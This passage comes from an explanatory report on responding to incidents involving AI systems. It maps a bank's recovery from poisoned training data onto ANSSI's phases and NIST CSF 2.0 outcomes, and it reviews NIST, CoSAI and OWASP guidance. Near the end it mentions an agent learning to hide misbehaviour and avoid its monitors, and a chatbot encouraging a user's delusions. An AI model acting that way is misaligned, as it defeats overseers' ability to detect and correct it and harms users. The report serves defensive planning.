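| Discovery to a correct start date | 4 days | Keeps labelled test cases ready for each payment type |
| Discovery to full service with a clean model | 2 weeks | Practises a rollback every quarter |
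| Versions kept beyond the minimum | 1 | Keeps versions for much longer than 56 days |

The last row is easy to leave out because nothing went wrong. The bank needed seven versions and had eight, and a review that covers only failures would not show how close it came to running out.

The review should also record what people knew when they made each decision. Restoring version 6 looks like an obvious mistake by week 16, but it looked like the safe choice on the first evening. Without this record, reviewers will blame an engineer for a reasonable guess, and the bank may not see that it needs a faster way to determine when an attack began.

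Lawyers may want to restrict access to the report. A National Law Review article written by members of a law firm recommends carrying out investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the organisation can keep them confidential in court. But engineers need to read the report to learn from it, so the bank could keep legal advice in a separate document and give the timeline and the list of changes to everyone who runs a model. Three months later, the bank should repeat the replay test, because by then somebody may have relaxed the checks on new accounts.

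## How the phases map to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The bank organised its response around ANSSI's sequence, but an auditor, insurer or business partner may well ask how it did against CSF 2.0. To answer, the bank has to match each step it took with an outcome in NIST's framework. Most steps have an obvious match, but eviction, which the bank was able to skip, does not, and eradication and reconstruction fit less well than their names suggest.

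### What a mapping claims

CSF outcomes describe states of affairs, such as "Incidents are contained", rather than actions. Mapping a response step to an outcome therefore means claiming that carrying out the step produces that outcome.

Nelson and colleagues make a weaker claim than that about NIST's own mappings. For instance, they link the CSF to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and say organisations can implement those controls to "help achieve" the CSF's outcomes. The weaker claim is safer. For example, the bank froze retraining on the first evening, which clearly belongs with containment. But version 10 kept scoring payments, so the freeze alone didn't contain the incident, and the bank also had to apply its fixed rules.

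A good way to test any mapping is to ask whether a team could do the step well and still not achieve the outcome. If so, someone has to check the outcome directly, because a list of completed tasks won't prove that the team achieved it.

Mappings also lose detail from one document to the next. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025) reproduces NIST's links from CSF outcomes to SP 800-53. Containment and eradication both map to the same control, IR-04, which covers incident handling in general. An auditor who confirms that the bank has IR-04 in place can't tell from this whether the bank removed the false feedback or only stopped adding more.

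### The steps and their CSF outcomes

Each CSF outcome has a code. In RS.MI-01, for example, RS stands for the Function Respond, MI for the Category Incident Mitigation, and 01 for the Subcategory on containment. The CSF has 106 Subcategories.

NIST's own mapping for incident response is coarse. Nelson and colleagues match the four phases of the 2012 guide with whole Functions. For example, they match "containment, eradication and recovery" with Respond and Recover, plus the Improvement Category. The table below is more detailed and uses the wording of their guide, but the match with ANSSI's steps is an interpretation that neither NIST nor ANSSI has endorsed.

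| Step | CSF 2.0 outcomes | One action for an AI system | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: authority | GV.RR-02 (roles and authority), GV.PO (policy) | Name the people who may take a model offline | Good |
| Governance: suppliers | GV.SC-05 (contracts), GV.SC-08 (suppliers in incident plans) | Require the model's supplier to freeze versions and keep logs on request | Good |
| Preparation | ID.AM-07 (data inventory), PR.DS-11 (backups), PR.PS-04 (logs) | Keep model versions for longer than an attack might go unnoticed | Good |
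| Detection: monitoring | DE.CM-06 (outside services), DE.CM-09 (systems and data) | Track the label rate separately for new accounts | Partial |
| Detection: analysis | DE.AE-02 to DE.AE-04 (analysis, correlation, scope), DE.AE-08 (declaring an incident) | Combine the ML team's statistics with the SOC's account records | Good |
| Crisis management | RS.MA-01 to RS.MA-04 (plan, triage, priority, escalation) | Give the model owner and the business owner seats in the crisis unit | Good |
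| Investigation | RS.AN-03 (cause), RS.AN-06 and RS.AN-07 (records and evidence), RS.AN-08 (magnitude) | Score known cases with every stored version to date the attack | Good |
| Notification | RS.CO-02 (notifying), RS.CO-03 (sharing information) | Warn the owner of every key that a compromised agent held | Good |
| Containment | RS.MI-01 | Freeze retraining and disable the agent's tools | Good |
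| Eviction | None of its own; parts of RS.MI-02, PR.AA-01 (credentials) and Recover | Revoke all pipeline credentials and replace the signing keys within a few hours | Poor |
| Eradication | RS.MI-02 | Remove poisoned records and withdraw every model trained on them | Partial |
| Reconstruction | RS.MA-05 (criteria for starting), RC.RP-01 to RC.RP-05 (restoring and checking), RC.CO (communication) | Retrain on clean data and replay the attack before release | Partial |
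| Review | RC.RP-06 (closing the incident), ID.IM-03 and ID.IM-04 (lessons and plans) | Record how many clean model versions were left | Good |

Monitoring maps only partly to the framework because a company could follow all the recommendations under DE.CM-09 and still miss poisoned feedback. Those recommendations cover email, login attempts, configuration changes, signs of tampering and the health of individual machines. The bank's fraudsters left nothing unusual in any of these, so the bank has to add its own checks on training labels.

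Nelson and colleagues also give each outcome a priority. High means that the outcome is a core activity of incident response for most organisations, and Medium means that it directly supports one. Every outcome in Detect, Respond and Recover is High. Backups are the only High outcome in Protect, and the authority to act, GV.RR-02, is Medium. The ratings do not rank outcomes by importance. Putting off GV.RR-02 would have been a mistake for the bank, which kept its last clean models only because an engineer had the authority to stop deletions.

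### Where the two frameworks disagree

The CSF lists outcomes but not the order in which to achieve them, whereas E3R is a project with ordered phases. Nelson and colleagues give some hints about timing. They place eradication after containment, and they want teams to check backups before using them and to fix the causes of an incident before returning a restored system to production. But these rules cover only individual steps, so a team could follow them all and still clean the outlying systems while the attacker controls the core.

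LiteLLM advised its customers to replace their secrets and look for the malicious file. Both steps have a place in the CSF, but a customer who replaced the secrets first could complete both and still lose the new secrets to the malware.

**Eviction is scattered over three Functions.** Nelson and colleagues give disabling breached accounts as an example of eradication, which is in Respond, and mention changing passwords as a recovery operation, which is in Recover. Credential management is in Protect. ANSSI wants all of this done together, within a few hours. A company that gives each Function to a different team could easily spread the work over several weeks, much as Trivy's maintainers spread their credential rotation over several days.

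Eviction should have its own outcome, even if it is only eradication applied to the most important systems, because a failure in the trusted core undoes the work everywhere else. A single outcome, "Incidents are eradicated", doesn't show whether the core is clean. NIST encourages organisations to customise the profile, so a company can add its own eviction outcome, such as "The attacker can no longer administer any system".

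Reconstruction starts earlier in E3R than the CSF seems to imply. RS.MA-05 calls for criteria that determine when recovery begins, which suggests that recovery follows response. In E3R, reconstruction runs alongside the other activities from the start. Eviction often depends on it, because defenders have to build a clean core before they can switch to it. If a company forbids all rebuilding before eviction, it might therefore never remove the attacker.

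The conflict is less serious than it looks, because Nelson and colleagues recommend under RC.RP-01 that recovery begin "during or after" the incident response, which allows an overlap. At the bank, recovery begins on day 2, when an engineer starts checking whether the servers can load old model versions, and eradication ends on day 14, when the bank withdraws version 10.

The simplest solution is to have two sets of criteria. The bank can start building and testing on isolated machines as soon as it has people to spare, without anyone's permission. Connecting the result to real payments requires the crisis unit's approval. RS.MA-05 is more useful for the second decision, where a mistake could harm customers.

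The sources use "eradication" differently. Nelson and colleagues define it as mitigating an incident's effects, and give the examples of deleting malware, disabling accounts and fixing the vulnerabilities the attacker used. ANSSI uses it to mean removing the attacker's remaining footholds, and doesn't expect to find them all. The CSF's wording, "Incidents are eradicated", is especially awkward for a model because it implies a yes-or-no answer, and no test can show that a repaired model has lost a hidden behaviour.

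Retraining makes the boundary between eradication and reconstruction harder to draw, because it removes the attacker's influence and produces the replacement model at the same time. The bank can record it under both RS.MI-02 and RC.RP-02, as long as it doesn't count one success as two independent pieces of evidence. It should write down what it did and how well that worked, rather than just answering yes. For example, it could write that version 12 flags 369 of the 400 test frauds, compared with 371 for the last clean version.

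### What each framework adds

E3R provides the order of work, the idea of a trusted core, and a way to choose between fast and thorough recovery. It starts once an organisation knows it has been attacked, so it offers little guidance on detecting attacks or writing suppliers' contracts.

The CSF covers those earlier tasks, and some of the advice attached to it would have helped in the Medicare case. Under RS.MA-02, Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents, monitoring the reports carefully and taking them seriously. Services Australia had a mailbox but checked it once a day. It then handled OpenAI's email as a vulnerability report, which falls under ID.RA-08 (Medium priority), rather than as an incident report, which falls under RS.MA-02 (High priority).

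In the guide, Nelson and colleagues also advise defenders to consult the legal department before redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, to keep watching them, because the attacker may do more damage while containment is delayed. The bank did something similar when it sent the fraudsters' replies to a separate store and left their accounts open. It should have had its lawyer approve this on the first evening, since some customers' money was still at risk.

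The CSF's other advantage is that many organisations already use it. A supplier in another country may never have heard of *endiguement*, but it can probably find RS.MI-01. The bank can therefore run its response as an E3R project and report on it in CSF terms, as long as nobody uses the CSF table to set the order of work.

### NIST's draft profile for AI

NIST has begun to explain what the CSF outcomes mean for AI. Its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596; Megas et al.), a preliminary draft from December 2025, examines those outcomes through three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI.

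Megas and colleagues give each outcome a priority in each Focus Area: 1 for High, 2 for Moderate or 3 for Foundational. They stress that Foundational doesn't mean low priority, and they call the ratings subjective. The table lists selected outcomes from Detect, Respond and Recover.

| CSF outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE.CM-06: outside services monitored | 1 | 2 | 2 | Log the requests to hosted AI services and their answers |
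| DE.CM-09: systems and data monitored | 1 | 1 | 2 | Track an AI system's actions, including any code it writes and runs |
| RS.MA-03: incidents categorised | 2 | 1 | 1 | Create new categories for AI incidents |
| RS.AN-03: cause established | 1 | 1 | 1 | Find new expertise and tools for attacks on models |
| RS.AN-07: evidence preserved | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep the data version, the training settings and the training date |
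| RS.MI-01: incident contained | 2 | 3 | 2 | Take away a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges |
| RS.MI-02: incident eradicated | 3 | 3 | 3 | Deal with poisoned training data |
| RC.RP-01: recovery plan carried out | 2 | 2 | 2 | Restore data, roll back or retrain, depending on the damage |
| RC.RP-03: backups checked | 2 | 2 | 3 | Test old models and datasets for poisoning or drift |
| RC.RP-05: restored systems checked | 3 | 3 | 2 | Look for poisoning that remains in a restored model |

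The draft is strongest on investigation. Of the 21 outcomes in Respond and Recover, only finding the cause and preserving the evidence have priority 1 under Secure. The bank's experience supports that choice, because finding the start date let it avoid restoring version 6. The advice on evidence is specific enough to use, and the bank's provenance records already contain most of the recommended information.

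The treatment of containment and eradication is much weaker. In the Secure column for both, Megas and colleagues write that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which is their phrase for cases where they consider an organisation's existing activities sufficient for AI. On containment, they add that AI incidents may move faster than people but that the containment methods are the same. That is hard to reconcile with the warning from NIST's workshop five months later that isolating one machine may not stop an agent.

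The draft lists the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues in its references, but its advice on eradication doesn't reflect them. Standard practice for a compromised server is to delete the malware and fix the vulnerability, but neither step changes a behaviour that a model has learned. Under recovery, Megas and colleagues do say that the worst cases may require retraining the model completely, but a team that read only the rows on Respond would miss this.

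Some of the best advice is in the Defend column, which a reader might skip because it covers AI that a security team uses for defence. The advice includes cutting an agent's privileges, dealing with poisoned data and checking restored models for leftover poisoning, all of which also apply to other AI systems. The bank has a clearer reason than most to read the column, because Megas and colleagues count preventing fraud among the uses of AI in defence. Companies that use AI only for other purposes, such as writing marketing copy, should read it too.

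The public could comment on the draft until January 30, 2026. NIST also held a workshop that month to gather suggestions for the next version. According to NIST's summary, the themes included governance, attack surfaces and the stability of the profile over time. Stability is a problem for such a document because the more precisely it describes an attack on today's agents, the sooner it will need revising.

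The Cyber AI Profile was still a draft in August 2026, according to the NIST page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). NIST warned that the draft could change significantly, so anyone who wants to write its priorities into a contract or an audit should check for a newer version first.

NIST is also preparing a more practical companion, a set of SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI. Megas and colleagues list separate versions for generative AI, predictive AI and agents. The predictive AI version would suit the bank's fraud model best.

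### The CoSAI and OWASP frameworks

Industry groups have written the procedures that SP 800-61r3 leaves out. CoSAI's AI Incident Response Framework is dated October 27, 2025, six months after NIST's guide. It contains playbooks for particular attacks, including poisoned training data, prompt injection and false entries in an agent's memory. The playbooks cover detection, triage, containment, eradication and communication, and are written in CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks.

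These steps fit the CSF easily. For instance, triage corresponds to RS.MA-02 and communication to RS.CO. A company can therefore keep the CSF as its list of outcomes and attach a CoSAI playbook to the response rows. Eviction isn't a separate step here either, so a company whose build system has been broken into still needs ANSSI's advice on changing everything at once.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, covers generative AI, so it fits the leaking mail assistant better than it fits a model that scores payments. OWASP's work is less closely connected to NIST's. Megas and colleagues cite other OWASP material on AI for finding causes, preserving evidence and notifying people, but none of it for containment or eradication. Their reference list doesn't include CoSAI's framework, which came out seven weeks before the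 draft. A team that followed only NIST's references would therefore find the least help with containment and eradication, the steps where models differ most from servers.

### Does AI need its own response process?

IR 8621, NIST's November 2026 report on its May workshop, makes the best-known official argument for change. It warns that traditional life cycles, built for conventional software, "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted by MeriTalk.

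Some speakers in the security industry put it more strongly. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, argued in an abstract published by NIST that traditional methods "were not designed for" AI infrastructure, which he described as short-lived, complex and often unlogged. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a talk by Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, who said that traditional incident response "no longer scales". Both companies sell help with this problem, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

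The case for a separate process has five premises:

1. Ordinary monitoring can miss an attack that takes place in a model's reasoning or through an agent's permitted actions.
2. Isolating a machine may not stop an agent that holds credentials for other services.
3. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same input can produce different outputs.
4. AI systems act faster than people can respond. Porter points out that a system may have made thousands of decisions before anyone investigates it.
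5. An AI system can do harm when nobody has attacked it.

The CSF leaves methods open, and the well-supported premises about monitoring, isolation, reproduction and speed all concern methods. RS.MI-01 requires a team to contain the incident, which it can do by revoking an agent's tokens at every service or by unplugging a server. Running a prompt 400 times to establish a cause is unusual, but it still falls under RS.AN-03. Speed isn't a new concern, since Nelson and colleagues already suggest that security tools should carry out some containment automatically.

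The objection that AI systems can cause harm without an attack is more serious because it concerns scope. SP 800-61r3 covers only adverse cybersecurity events, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. A SOC couldn't do much about that case anyway. The people who trained the model and wrote its instructions could do more, with advice from someone who understands the harm.

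This gap may be smaller than those who point to it think. Porter predicted that at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions would come from internal violations of company policy, such as oversharing information, unacceptable use or misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. TechTarget doesn't report how he arrived at the figure. Even if he is right, SP 800-61r3 already counts a violation of security or acceptable use policies as an incident, so it covers an employee who pastes customer records into a forbidden chatbot. It doesn't cover behaviour that does harm without breaking any rule.

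The opposing view, reflected in US policy, is that existing processes are sufficient once organisations add AI to them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, calls for AI incident response to become part of "existing incident response doctrine". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October 2026 practices for agents draw on SP 800-61r3 and refer to CSF 2.0. The Secure column of the draft Cyber AI Profile rates standard practices as sufficient for 14 of the 21 outcomes in Respond and Recover. Participants in ANSSI's crisis exercise also tended towards this view.

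This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. NIST wrote the practices to carry out the Action Plan and used existing doctrine partly because it was instructed to, so the agreement isn't an independent finding that the doctrine works. The outcomes are also so general that they are almost certain to apply, and a process can include all the right goals without giving a team any way to reach them. For example, "Incidents are eradicated" is a sensible goal for a backdoored language model, but nobody knows how to verify it.

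A better argument for keeping one process is that nobody knows the cause at the start. When the mail assistant sends a file to a stranger, the company can't yet tell whether the cause was an injected instruction or a simple mistake. With two processes, it would have to choose one before investigating, and it could lose the evidence if it chose wrong. Attacks on AI also tend to involve ordinary systems. The people who compromised LiteLLM stole publishing credentials, and an AI specialist would have struggled to recover them without help from a security team.

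On balance, most organisations need new procedures within a common process. They should have one place to report incidents and one crisis unit, with separate playbooks for poisoned data, hijacked agents and harmful output. The bank's case supports this. There was no attacker to evict, and each of the other steps at least partly matches the CSF.

Developers who train agents are the most likely exception. They must ensure that recovery doesn't teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, and the CSF has no outcome for that. RC.RP-05 comes closest, but it covers only whether a restored system is sound and works normally. An agent that had learned to avoid its monitors could pass that check. Ordinary servers don't learn from how their owners repair them, so this is one place where the old life cycle is incomplete.

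The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both want to update incident response. The sentence saying that life cycles "may fracture" ends by making such an update a priority. When NIST announced the workshop, it said only that AI incidents "may require new methods". Raunak and Cihon presented the disagreement to participants as two questions: whether the existing guidance is sufficient, and whether AI incidents are any different.

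### The planned revision of SP 800-61

Under NIST's plan, a revised SP 800-61 may include a Part A that extends the existing process to cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A Part B on misuse and malfunction is less certain. MeriTalk reports that related guidance would cover training and test data, models, agents, infrastructure and the supply chain. NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to include events in a model's life cycle, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST could also change SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information.

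The scope of Part A isn't yet clear. Nelson points out that in some incidents only the attacker uses AI, for example to run a campaign automatically, and that SP 800-61r3 doesn't assume the defenders have any AI. A small company hit by such an attack needs faster containment, but not guidance on model versions or training data. If Part A covers every incident in which anyone uses AI, it will soon cover nearly all incidents, and most of its readers will have to skip the parts about protecting models.

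The division into two parts also brings back the problem of the first hour, because readers have to know whether an attack took place before they can choose a part, and investigations often establish that last. NIST could avoid this by starting both parts with the same steps: preserving the evidence, limiting what the system can do, and telling both the SOC and the ML team. The parts would then diverge only when responders have some idea of the cause.

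NIST plans to work out the details with a new community of interest through workshops and tabletop exercises. Task Group 8, a separate group in its AI consortium, focuses on monitoring and containing agents and has already commented on the October practices. The last revision of SP 800-61 appeared almost 13 years after the edition it replaced, and the next has no deadline, so an organisation that runs AI systems today can't sensibly wait for it.

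A customer can act now by seeking the contract terms that the workshop's participants wanted: audit rights, incident notices and commitments to supply evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the records needed for an investigation, and that buying through an intermediary can further limit a customer's access to them. These terms belong under GV.SC-05 in the current CSF, and a customer has far more power to obtain them before signing than during an incident.
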